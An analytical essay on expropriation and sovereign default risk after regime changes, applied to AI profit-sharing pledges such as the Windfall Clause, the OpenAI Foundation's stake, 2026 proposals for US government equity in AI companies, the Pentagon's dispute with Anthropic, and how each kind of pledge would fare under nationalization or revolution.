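In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated David Jodice's 1980 study of fifty developing countries and doubted that political instability had much to do with expropriation. Jodice had found that internal war was one of the main influences on expropriation between 1968 and 1976. When Minor used the published versions of Jodice's data, internal war explained at most 6.5 per cent of the variation between countries. In 35 of the fifty, internal war had declined since the previous decade. Minor concluded that economic trouble causes both unrest and expropriation, which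 makes them look more closely connected than they are.

This is a good argument against treating every riot as a warning of nationalization. It is weaker against Kennedy's findings, because the internal war index counted armed attacks, assassinations and deaths from political violence, not changes of government. A coup can bring an expropriating government to power with hardly any deaths.

Newer data also complicate the economic explanation. Jensen, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Crisis and contract breach*, studied expropriations from 1971 to 2006 and found fewer during economic crises. They argue that a government in crisis needs investors and lenders too badly to risk frightening them. Some of their evidence also suggests that governments borrowing from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank expropriated less. The crisis finding may be compatible with Jodice's, which was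 based on how unstable a country's export earnings were. A country with unstable earnings could seize more companies over the years while avoiding seizures during a crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2012 survey by the World Bank's political risk insurer, in which 9 per cent of executives said their firm had experienced an expropriation in the previous three years. In the same survey, 37 per cent reported a breach of contract by a government, though the two groups may overlap. These are percentages of executives, not of governments, and they are high partly because a multinational firm may operate in dozens of countries and several firms may report the same seizure.

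### Whether default and expropriation go together

If breaking one promise makes investors distrust all of a government's other promises, a government that has defaulted has little reputation left to lose by seizing foreign companies. Defaults and expropriations should then tend to happen together. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright 2008) tested this with data for 1929 to 2004. The table counts the countries in each group.

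| | Never expropriated | Expropriated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 |
| Defaulted at least once | 35 | 60 |

Nearly 70 per cent of the countries either both defaulted and expropriated or did neither, compared with about 49 per cent that would be expected if the two were unrelated. But countries rarely did both at the same time. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, and expropriations in the 1970s. Eden, Kraay and Qian, in *Sovereign defaults and expropriations*, found the same pattern in developing countries since the 1970s. Over the long run, the same countries did both, but in the short run doing one did not make the other more likely.

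Default and expropriation are tempting at different times. Suppose a state owes lenders 10 million dollars a year, and a foreign-owned mine sends 30 per cent of its output abroad. In a boom the mine produces 100 million dollars, so the state would gain 30 million that year by seizing it. In a slump the mine produces 20 million, and the gain is only 6 million. The loan costs 10 million in either year but is hardest to pay in the slump. In Tomz and Wright's model, a government that is not too worried about risk will therefore default in bad times and expropriate in good ones. A very cautious government may do both in bad times, because it needs the money most then.

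The number of expropriations also depends on how much foreign-owned property there is to take. Kobrin found that governments had already nationalized nearly all foreign-owned mines and oilfields in developing countries by 1976. Foreign money then came increasingly as loans, and a wave of defaults followed. Expropriations increased again after the mid-1990s but stayed below the level of the 1970s. The low numbers of the 1980s may therefore reflect how little was left to seize as much as governments' respect for property.

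Tomz and Wright described their database as preliminary, and it misses important seizures. It lists China, Poland and Romania as countries that defaulted but never expropriated, although communist governments in all three took over foreign-owned firms after the Second World War. Counting these countries as having done both would strengthen the long-run link between default and expropriation, and would add cases in which both followed a change of regime.

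A new government can break one kind of promise and keep another. In 1979, Iran's new government nationalized whole industries while it was still repaying American banks.

### Alliances after a change of leader

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studies military alliances, a kind of promise that involves no money. It finds that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous one had. In democracies, this kind of change made no clear difference.

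This suggests that a change in the people who keep a leader in power matters more than a change of leader. A palace coup that replaces one general with another may leave every promise in place. But alliances are only roughly comparable to debts, because a government can leave an alliance without taking anyone's money and may have no lenders to reassure afterwards.

### From repudiations to regime changes

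Nine of the ten total losses followed the fall of a government or the end of a state. But a far smaller share of such upheavals led to a repudiation, and a lender worried about a coup needs that share to estimate the risk.

The numerator of that fraction is fairly well known. New governments in continuing states repudiated debt six times, or eight if Romania and Yugoslavia are included. The denominator is the number of times since 1815 that a new government took power by force in a country that owed money to private foreign lenders. No good count of these cases exists, so the table uses a wide range of assumptions.

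| Assumption | Repudiations | Forcible changes of government | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 600 | 1% |
| Middle | 6 | 300 | 2% |
| High | 8 | 150 | 5% |

Kennedy's figures of more than 300 governments in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985 imply at least 220 changes of government. The only total loss in those years was Cuba's, and Cuba was probably not among the 79 countries. With no repudiations in 220 changes, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent. However, many of the changes were peaceful, and some of the countries owed little to private lenders. If only 70 of them were forcible changes in indebted countries, the rate could be as high as 4 per cent. These figures are consistent with the table but do little to narrow the range.

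Even 5 per cent may be too low for repudiation defined more broadly, because the data leave out governments that cancelled only some of their predecessors' debts, or cancelled debts owed to other states. But the rate seems to have fallen. The data show no total loss that began after 1960, despite many coups and revolutions since.

The same calculation gives a higher rate for mass expropriation. Kennedy's 28 governments were fewer than one in ten of the 300 in the 79 countries, and 19 of them had come to power violently. If between a third and a half of all 300 came to power violently, 13 to 19 per cent of those that did became mass expropriators. The figure of a third to a half is also an assumption, and the rate applies to a period when anti-colonial feeling was strong and foreigners still owned many mines and oilfields. But on these figures, a coup was a much greater risk to foreign companies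 than to bondholders.

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of regime change. Most coups replace the leaders and leave the economy as it was. Far fewer new governments set out to change who owns what, and those that do are much more dangerous to creditors. Of five famous social revolutions, those in Russia, China and Cuba led to repudiation, while those in Iran and Nicaragua did not. Three out of five is far higher than 2 per cent, but it surely exaggerates the risk, because these revolutions are famous partly for what they did to property and debt.

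## AI sharing pledges and the routes to government control of AI firms

A government can take over an industry without a revolution, as Mexico did with its oil industry in 1938. In June 2026, President Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for public stakes in America's leading AI companies. By then, OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic had promised to give others part of the gains they expected from AI. Some of these promises are much more legally binding than others.

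### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out in detail how an AI company could bind itself in advance, by contract, to donate part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The other party would be a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the general good. OpenAI helped fund the research.

The amount the company owes depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total output. The first two columns of the table give an illustrative schedule from O'Keefe and colleagues. The third applies it to a GWP of $120 trillion, roughly the current level.

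| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this bracket | Profit if GWP is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. In one of the proposal's examples, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profit.

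No company in history seems to have reached the 20 per cent bracket. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was above the first threshold, while Apple's profit was about 0.06 per cent of gross world product. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion, less than half the profit that would trigger the smallest payment. A company can therefore sign at little expected cost while huge profits look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign once they expected such profits. No leading AI company appears to have signed.

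The proposal discusses state takeover mainly as a risk that the clause might reduce. A government might hesitate to expropriate a company whose profits its own citizens were going to share, and other countries would object if it did. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the clause to help mostly against foreign governments. It would probably do little to restrain the United States, where the leading companies are based, because the countries that lost out would have few ways to retaliate. They also thought signing might have the opposite effect, making a company a target for nationalization by suggesting that it expected colossal profits.

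The proposal is more specific about taxes. It suggests that an independent body could let a suitable tax replace the payments, so that a company would not in effect pay twice.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic's founders have promised

A company can replace a sharing promise with a quite different one without any change of government or owner, as OpenAI did in October 2025. Its first outside investors could originally earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and its nonprofit parent would receive the rest. OpenAI dropped these caps when it restructured, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a stake in the company of about 26 per cent, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

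The foundation's stake is the firmest of the current arrangements, because the foundation already owns the shares and must use its property for charitable purposes. Its percentage stake has probably fallen since 2025 as OpenAI has sold new shares. The foundation also announced that it would spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI, though its board can presumably revise that plan.

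Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's stock market filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. They can therefore give away most of their wealth and keep this control.

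The founders' pledges are personal, so they do not bind Anthropic. American courts sometimes enforce promises to charities, but a court would have little to enforce unless a founder had promised a definite gift to a named charity. Once a founder has transferred shares, the recipient owns them and no longer depends on the pledge.

### The equity proposals of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI-driven growth. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had also been privately suggesting a government ownership stake to officials. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (Irish Times, 2026) described the talks as early. *OpenAI reportedly wants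 all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) says Altman's idea included the other leading AI companies also giving 5 per cent. No agreement appears to have followed.

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take ten times as much, through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies, paid in shares. It would apply to those with annual revenue of at least $200 million, according to 杨 (2026), *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The shares would go into a fund that pays dividends to the public and supports housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

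McNeal (2026) writes in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country $1,000 from an initial 5 per cent dividend. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of the roughly 345 million people in the United States. If the fund's half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, so the estimate presumably includes the giant listed technology groups as well as companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

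In a company worth $1 trillion, Altman's 5 per cent would be worth $50 billion, or about $145 for each American. Sanders's 50 per cent would be worth $500 billion, or about $1,450 each.

| Pledge or proposal | Who would benefit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | People worldwide | Proposal; would bind a company that signed |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The foundation's charitable causes | Binding; the foundation owns them |
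| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Health and AI safety projects | Intention |
| Anthropic founders' 80 per cent | Recipients the founders choose | Intention until they transfer shares |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Americans | Proposal |
| 5 per cent from each leading company | Americans, through the government | Proposal; early talks in July |
| Sanders's 50 per cent equity tax | Americans | Bill; not law |

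Sanders released the text of the bill on 18 June. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though he could introduce it again.

### Buying, taxing and seizing

The Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials, according to a Cato Institute estimate reported by Lichtenberg. Some of these stakes are ordinary shares, and others are warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. A few are "golden shares", which carry special powers, such as a veto over certain decisions, and can give a government a good deal of control for very little money.

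Buying a majority of a leading AI company would be expensive, and it might be impossible if the people in control refused to sell. O'Keefe and colleagues note that boards can defend themselves with a "poison pill", a rule that typically lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once someone acquires more than a set proportion of the company's shares, sometimes as little as 10 per cent. They add that the corporate structure of Alphabet, Google's parent, makes a hostile purchase impossible. The Anthropic founders' special share would also be an obstacle.

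Congress could get around such defences by ordering companies to hand over shares. To pay Sanders's tax in new shares, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's percentage. The government would then have as many board seats as the other owners, along with the power to block decisions that harm the public. With exactly half the votes, it could stop the company from acting but would need other shareholders' support to make it act. Opponents would probably challenge the tax in court as a taking of property that requires compensation.

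In an emergency, a president might try to seize a company. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he needed authority from Congress. The 1948 draft law does let the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, a phrase that fits an AI model badly. Congress could pass a broader law quickly if it was frightened enough. Even then, the government could copy a model in a short time but could not easily stop the engineers who understood it from resigning.

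### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also pressure a company through contracts and regulation, without owning any of it. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War (a secondary name for the Department of Defense) involved several such methods within five months.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon originally accepted them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to ensure within 180 days that all its AI contracts permitted "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. It argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their fundamental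 rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, unless the company gave in by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's main section gives the government two kinds of power. It can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept contracts and can allocate services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. It has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

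The reach of this second power would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the law arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product and courts are sceptical when the government claims sweeping powers from an ambiguous law. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

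Even a successful order would have let the government control only what Anthropic supplied to it, without giving it any ownership of the company. As of February, the Act was due to expire in September 2026, so any order after that would depend on Congress renewing it.

Democrats criticized the threat. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea, Lawfare reported, and it tried to exclude Anthropic instead. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with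 Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over each. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations and the ban on dealings with contractors, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights. ABC News reported the ruling in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its own systems. The department was already close to moving all its classified work to other companies' models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

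On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in late November.

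The contract was a small loss for Anthropic, since even the full $200 million was only about 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue at the May 2026 rate. The ban on dealings with contractors could have done far more damage, but the courts stopped it. The Pentagon never got Claude on the terms it wanted, but by 1 May xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to provide AI for its classified systems.

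The Commerce Department had more immediate success with a separate order. On 12 June it required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. The department lifted the order on 30 June. It had in effect kept two of the company's main products off the market worldwide for 18 days, without a new law or any shares in the company.

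### Arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues that AI will create trillions of dollars, that this money should benefit everyone, and that a few very rich people should not control a technology that will change everyone's lives. McNeal adds that AI companies trained their models on other people's work but keep the profits. Trump argues more like an investor, and has said that public stakes would make Americans partners in the AI revolution. Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in the gains.

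David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Sanders that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could bring Chinese-style social control to America. The Pentagon dispute gives this fear some support, because the government was trying to remove a company's restriction on surveillance. With half the board seats, the government could have pressed the same demand from inside the company. The Sanders bill would put an independent commission in charge of the fund, which should help only if later presidents could not easily replace its members.

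Lichtenberg objects that a public stake in OpenAI could amount to a bailout, since the company's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. That is a good reason not to buy shares, but a much weaker objection to Sanders's tax or Altman's 5 per cent, because the government would get those shares for nothing. The government could still lose money later if it felt obliged to rescue companies it partly owned. Even a small stake would also give it a financial reason to regulate them lightly.

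O'Keefe and colleagues accept that democratic governments often have a better claim than private donors to decide how to distribute wealth from AI. Their main worry about relying on national taxes is that most of the money would stay in the country that collects them. The American proposals of 2026, for example, would pay Americans, although people elsewhere may also lose work to AI.

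## Which AI sharing pledges would survive nationalization or a change of regime

A government that took over an AI company would have to decide whether to honor the company's promises to give money away. In the United States, a foundation that already owned shares could demand payment for them, while a charity with only a promise of future profits might get nothing. A revolutionary government might ignore both claims, leaving the beneficiaries to depend mostly on any assets they controlled abroad. No government has yet taken over a leading AI company, but in 2008 Britain nationalized a bank that had promised to share its profits.

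### How Britain ended Northern Rock's pledge

When the Northern Rock building society became a bank in 1997, it founded a charity for north-east England and Cumbria and signed a deed promising it 5 per cent of annual pre-tax profits. The charity also held special shares that would be worth 15 per cent of the bank if another firm took it over. According to Robinson's *Northern Rock Foundation History and Achievements* (2015), the directors knew the bank might lose its independence and wanted a takeover to leave the charity with a permanent endowment. The charity received £31.3 million from the bank's profits in 2006, and by mid-2007 the charity thought a takeover might bring it £1 billion.

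In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, and the following February the government nationalized the bank. HM Treasury's *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008) transferred all the shares to the state "free from all trusts, liabilities and incumbrances" and terminated the deed under which the bank gave away a share of its profits. The same order preserved some of the bank group's other contracts, which the government needed, by stopping the takeover from triggering their default or termination clauses.

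The charity got nothing for its shares because the law required an independent valuer to assume that the bank had lost all its public support, at a time when it owed the Bank of England £25.3 billion. The Upper Tribunal upheld his valuation of nil in *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011).

Public pressure did more for the charity than its legal rights. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, committed the nationalized bank to pay the charity £15 million a year for three years, about half of what it had received in 2006. A later promise of 1 per cent of profits produced nothing, because the bank was losing money. Virgin Money, which bought part of the bank in 2012, gave £1.5 million over two years and then stopped. In 2014 the trustees asked the government for a share of the profits from the part of the bank it had kept. The government refused, and the trustees began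 preparing to close the charity.

The Northern Rock case helps show how easily a government with a majority in parliament can single out a charitable promise. It is a poor guide to what an AI company's shares would fetch, since the bank was failing and a government would more likely want an AI company because it was succeeding.

### A company's contract or charter clause

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company's promise to donate windfall profits would bind it even if the recipient gave nothing in return, because American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. California and New York also require evidence that someone acted on the promise, but setting up a body to distribute the money should meet that requirement.

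If the state bought the company's shares, the contract would stay in force, because the company would be the same legal person with a new owner. If the state instead bought the company's assets, such as its models and chips, the company would still owe the gifts but would have lost the business meant to fund them. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the sale price towards the company's profit. Under their illustrative schedule, a company that made a $1 trillion profit from the sale would owe about $8.8 billion if world output were $120 trillion. The recipients would have no claim on the profits the state later made with the assets.

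A promise in the company's charter is weaker, because owners can usually amend a charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. If the state owned all the shares, no outsider could sue.

If the US government seized the company, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation" for the private property it took. Courts normally set this at the market value of what the owner lost. Shareholders would clearly qualify, but a charity with a claim to future profits might not.

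The precedent least favorable to the charity is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output of plate for 1918, so Omnia never got its steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, and owed Omnia nothing. A charity would be in much the same position if the government took an AI company's models and computers. Mexico's attorney general gave a similar explanation of why royalty holders lost their share of the oil in 1938.

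The charity would do better if it had a lien, a legal claim on particular assets that secures the company's debt to it. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on some unfinished navy boats. When the government took the boats, the liens became unenforceable, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the suppliers compensation.

Congress could also cancel the contract by law. The Constitution's ban on impairing contracts applies only to the states. In the early 1930s many American contracts promised payment in gold or its equivalent, to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. Congress voided these clauses in 1933, and two years later, in the first of the Gold Clause cases, the Supreme Court upheld the law for private contracts by five votes to four. Cancelling the pledge of a company that the government had just bought would be harder to defend, because the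 government would be saving itself money. A court might see that as taking the charity's property, but the question is open.

An election would not by itself affect a private contract, but a revolutionary government could cancel one by decree. The recipient could then collect only if the contract was governed by foreign law and the company had assets abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and reliable enforcement, although they were mainly worried about a company too powerful to sue.

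### What a state gains by dropping the pledge

Suppose a company would be worth $1,000 billion without its pledge, and has promised gifts with a present value of $50 billion. If investors expect it to keep the promise, its shares are worth $950 billion, and a state that took it over at market value would owe shareholders that amount. The table shows each group's gain or loss from the takeover, in billions of dollars.

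| What the state does | State | Former owners | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 950 and honours the pledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 950 and drops the pledge | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Pays 1,000 and honours the pledge | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Pays 1,000 and drops the pledge | 0 | +50 | −50 |
| Pays nothing and honours the pledge | +950 | −950 | 0 |
| Pays nothing and drops the pledge | +1,000 | −950 | −50 |

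If the state pays $950 billion for the company, the owners have no financial reason to defend the pledge, because they get the same amount whether or not the state keeps it. They might even argue that the takeover ends the pledge, so the company is worth the full $1,000 billion. If they won, they would receive the beneficiaries' $50 billion.

The result also depends on how likely investors thought the company was to keep the pledge. If they put the chance at only 60 per cent, the shares would be worth $970 billion. A state that bought at that price would lose $20 billion by honouring the pledge in full and gain $30 billion by dropping it. The state would therefore lose more by keeping a pledge that investors had doubted more.

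The state could avoid the problem by paying the owners $950 billion and the beneficiaries $50 billion at the same time. It would pay the same total for an identical company that had promised nothing.

### Shares that a foundation or public fund already holds

A foundation that owns shares would receive part of the purchase price. If the state bought OpenAI for $1 trillion, a foundation with a 26 per cent stake would receive $260 billion and would still have to spend it on its charitable purposes. But it would lose any later gains. If the company then grew tenfold in value, the same stake would have been worth $2.6 trillion.

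The Northern Rock order also extinguished rights to receive shares in the future. An American court would probably treat as property the OpenAI Foundation's right to extra shares if the share price soars, but it would have to value a payoff that the takeover had made impossible.

A tax paid in shares, like the one Senator Sanders has proposed, could be worse for a foundation than a purchase, because it would cut a 26 per cent stake to 13 per cent. If the courts accepted it as a tax, the government would owe the foundation no compensation.

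The personal pledges of Anthropic's founders would survive fairly well if a government bought the company, because the founders would receive cash for their shares and could still give 80 per cent of it away. If the government seized the company without compensation, they would have nothing from it to give.

The Carl Zeiss Foundation in Germany lost its companies to a new regime but survived because some of the companies' staff had moved west. The physicist Ernst Abbe gave the foundation his shares in the optics firm Carl Zeiss in 1891, and it mainly supported science at the University of Jena. According to the foundation's own chronology, the Nazis installed a loyal party member as its commissioner in 1933 and had its statute rewritten. In 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated its companies in Jena.

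By then, American troops had taken 122 key employees west, where some of them had started a new optical factory. In 1949 West German authorities let the foundation move its legal seat there, while another foundation of the same name continued in Jena. The two merged in the 1990s, and the foundation resumed its funding of science in 2006. The foundation survived, but the University of Jena lost the income from the foundation's local companies for more than half a century. An AI company's engineers could also start again abroad, especially if they had a copy of the models, but that might not help the original beneficiaries.

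A public fund is more exposed to ordinary politics, because its shares already belong to the state. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. A later Congress could sell the shares or spend the dividends on something else, and citizens who expected payments would probably have no claim.

Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but only a statute sets the dividend formula. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, holding that the dividend depended on a yearly decision by the legislature.

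### Promises in a statute

A statute can require a company to share its gains no matter who owns it, but officials may stop enforcing the statute after a government takeover. In 2008 Congress told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies, to pay a small charge on new business into funds for affordable housing. Later that year the government took control of both companies, and their regulator suspended the payments. Housing campaigners sued, but a judge dismissed the case, partly because they lacked standing, according to American Banker's *The Other Fannie and Freddie Lawsuit*.

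The campaigners then had to rely on persuasion. *Statement from Sheila Crowley and Rachel LaForest* (October 2014) urged the regulator's new director, Mel Watt, to lift the suspension, and he did that December. The payments had stopped for six years even though the statute requiring them had not changed.

The companies' shareholders, who had contracts, did better in court. They persuaded a jury that the regulator acted in bad faith when it changed the terms of the takeover. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld their $812 million award, as their law firm, BLB&G (2026), announced.

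Whether Congress can break a federal promise without paying depends largely on whether the promise was a contract. In the Gold Clause case *Perry v. United States* (1935), the owner of a $10,000 government bond demanded about $16,931 because the price of gold had risen. The Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise, but it awarded him nothing extra because he had not shown a loss of buying power. Beneficiaries of an AI pledge could also recover nothing if they proved a breach but could not prove how much their promised share of future profits was worth.

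*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is more encouraging. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. If the state signed a contract with the beneficiaries of a sharing pledge when it bought an AI company, the beneficiaries could likewise argue for damages if a later government broke it.

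A promise that exists only in a statute is usually weaker. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of a deported immigrant who had paid into Social Security for 19 years, holding that he had no property right to it. But in 2020 it ruled that the government owed health insurers about $12 billion under a law that had promised to cover part of their losses. Beneficiaries might therefore be able to claim unpaid AI dividends for past years, but they probably could not stop Congress from ending future ones. After a coup, a new regime could repeal the law by decree.

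### A head of government's declaration

A leader's public promise can bind a state in international law even if nobody has accepted it or given anything in return. In 1974 France's president and ministers said that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after that year's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and meant to be bound by them.

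Such a promise also binds later governments, but only to its exact terms. In 1995 a new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced more tests, this time underground. New Zealand asked the court to reopen the 1974 case, but the court refused because that case had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

A promise to share AI profits would not easily count as binding. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on unilateral declarations require clear and specific terms and favour a narrow reading when there is doubt. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided that Mali's president had not bound his country with a remark to a journalist about a border dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware treated Mexico's 1923 oil assurances as statements of policy, partly because the commissioners who gave them had no authority to make a treaty. A president's speech promising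 that "everyone will benefit" from AI would almost certainly be too vague, but a promise to pay poorer countries 2 per cent of a state-owned company's profits for twenty years might be specific enough.

American presidents also can't spend money that Congress has not approved. In 2014 Barack Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, and his administration paid $1 billion. Donald Trump stopped the payments in 2017. Joe Biden's administration paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more, and in 2025 Trump cancelled the remaining $4 billion. Each time, an ordinary change of government was enough to stop the payments, and no court made the United States pay.

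### A treaty

A treaty to share AI profits would bind the state whether or not it owned the companies, and would still bind it after a revolution. Iran's revolutionary government, for example, remained bound by the shah's 1955 treaty with the United States. But many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, often of a year. In practice American presidents can do this without Congress, and Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice. Withdrawal normally ends only future obligations, so a state would still owe any payments already due.

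A government without a right to withdraw might claim that circumstances had changed. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accepts this as a ground for withdrawal only if the change was unforeseen, concerned an essential basis of the agreement and radically transformed what the parties still had to do. After communism fell, Hungary tried to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, arguing in part that political and economic conditions had changed. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. A state that had promised to share enormous AI profits could hardly argue that it had not foreseen them. It would have a better argument if AI had unexpectedly become decisive in war.

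States can also weaken a sharing treaty before there is anything to share. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made deep-sea minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and would have required mining companies to transfer technology to poorer countries. Rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that requirement.

The table assumes American law for purchases and seizures, and a new regime that does not choose to keep the pledge.

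| Form of pledge | Purchase | Seizure | Ordinary change of government | Revolution or coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's contract | Survives a share purchase; covers only the sale price if the state buys the assets | Doubtful claim to compensation, better with a lien | Survives unless a new law cancels it | Lost at home; perhaps collectable abroad |
| Charter clause | New owner can remove it | New owner can remove it | Survives | Lost |
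| Foundation's shares | Foundation gets the market price but no later gains | Same, if courts enforce compensation | Survive | Lost at home; assets abroad may survive |
| Public fund's shares | State decides | State decides | New lawmakers can redirect them | New rulers decide |
| Statute | Survives, but officials may suspend payments | Same | Repealable; past payments may still be due | Repealable by decree |
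| Leader's declaration | Unaffected | Unaffected | Binding only if clear and specific; easy to ignore | Same |
| Treaty | Still binds the state | Still binds the state | Binds until withdrawal takes effect | Still binds, but hard to enforce |

### Why a gift is easier to drop than a debt

Most new governments have not repudiated the debts they inherited, but this is only weak evidence that they would honour AI pledges. Lenders can respond to repudiation by refusing new loans, while the beneficiaries of a sharing pledge usually have nothing to withhold. A state with large profits from AI might not need loans.

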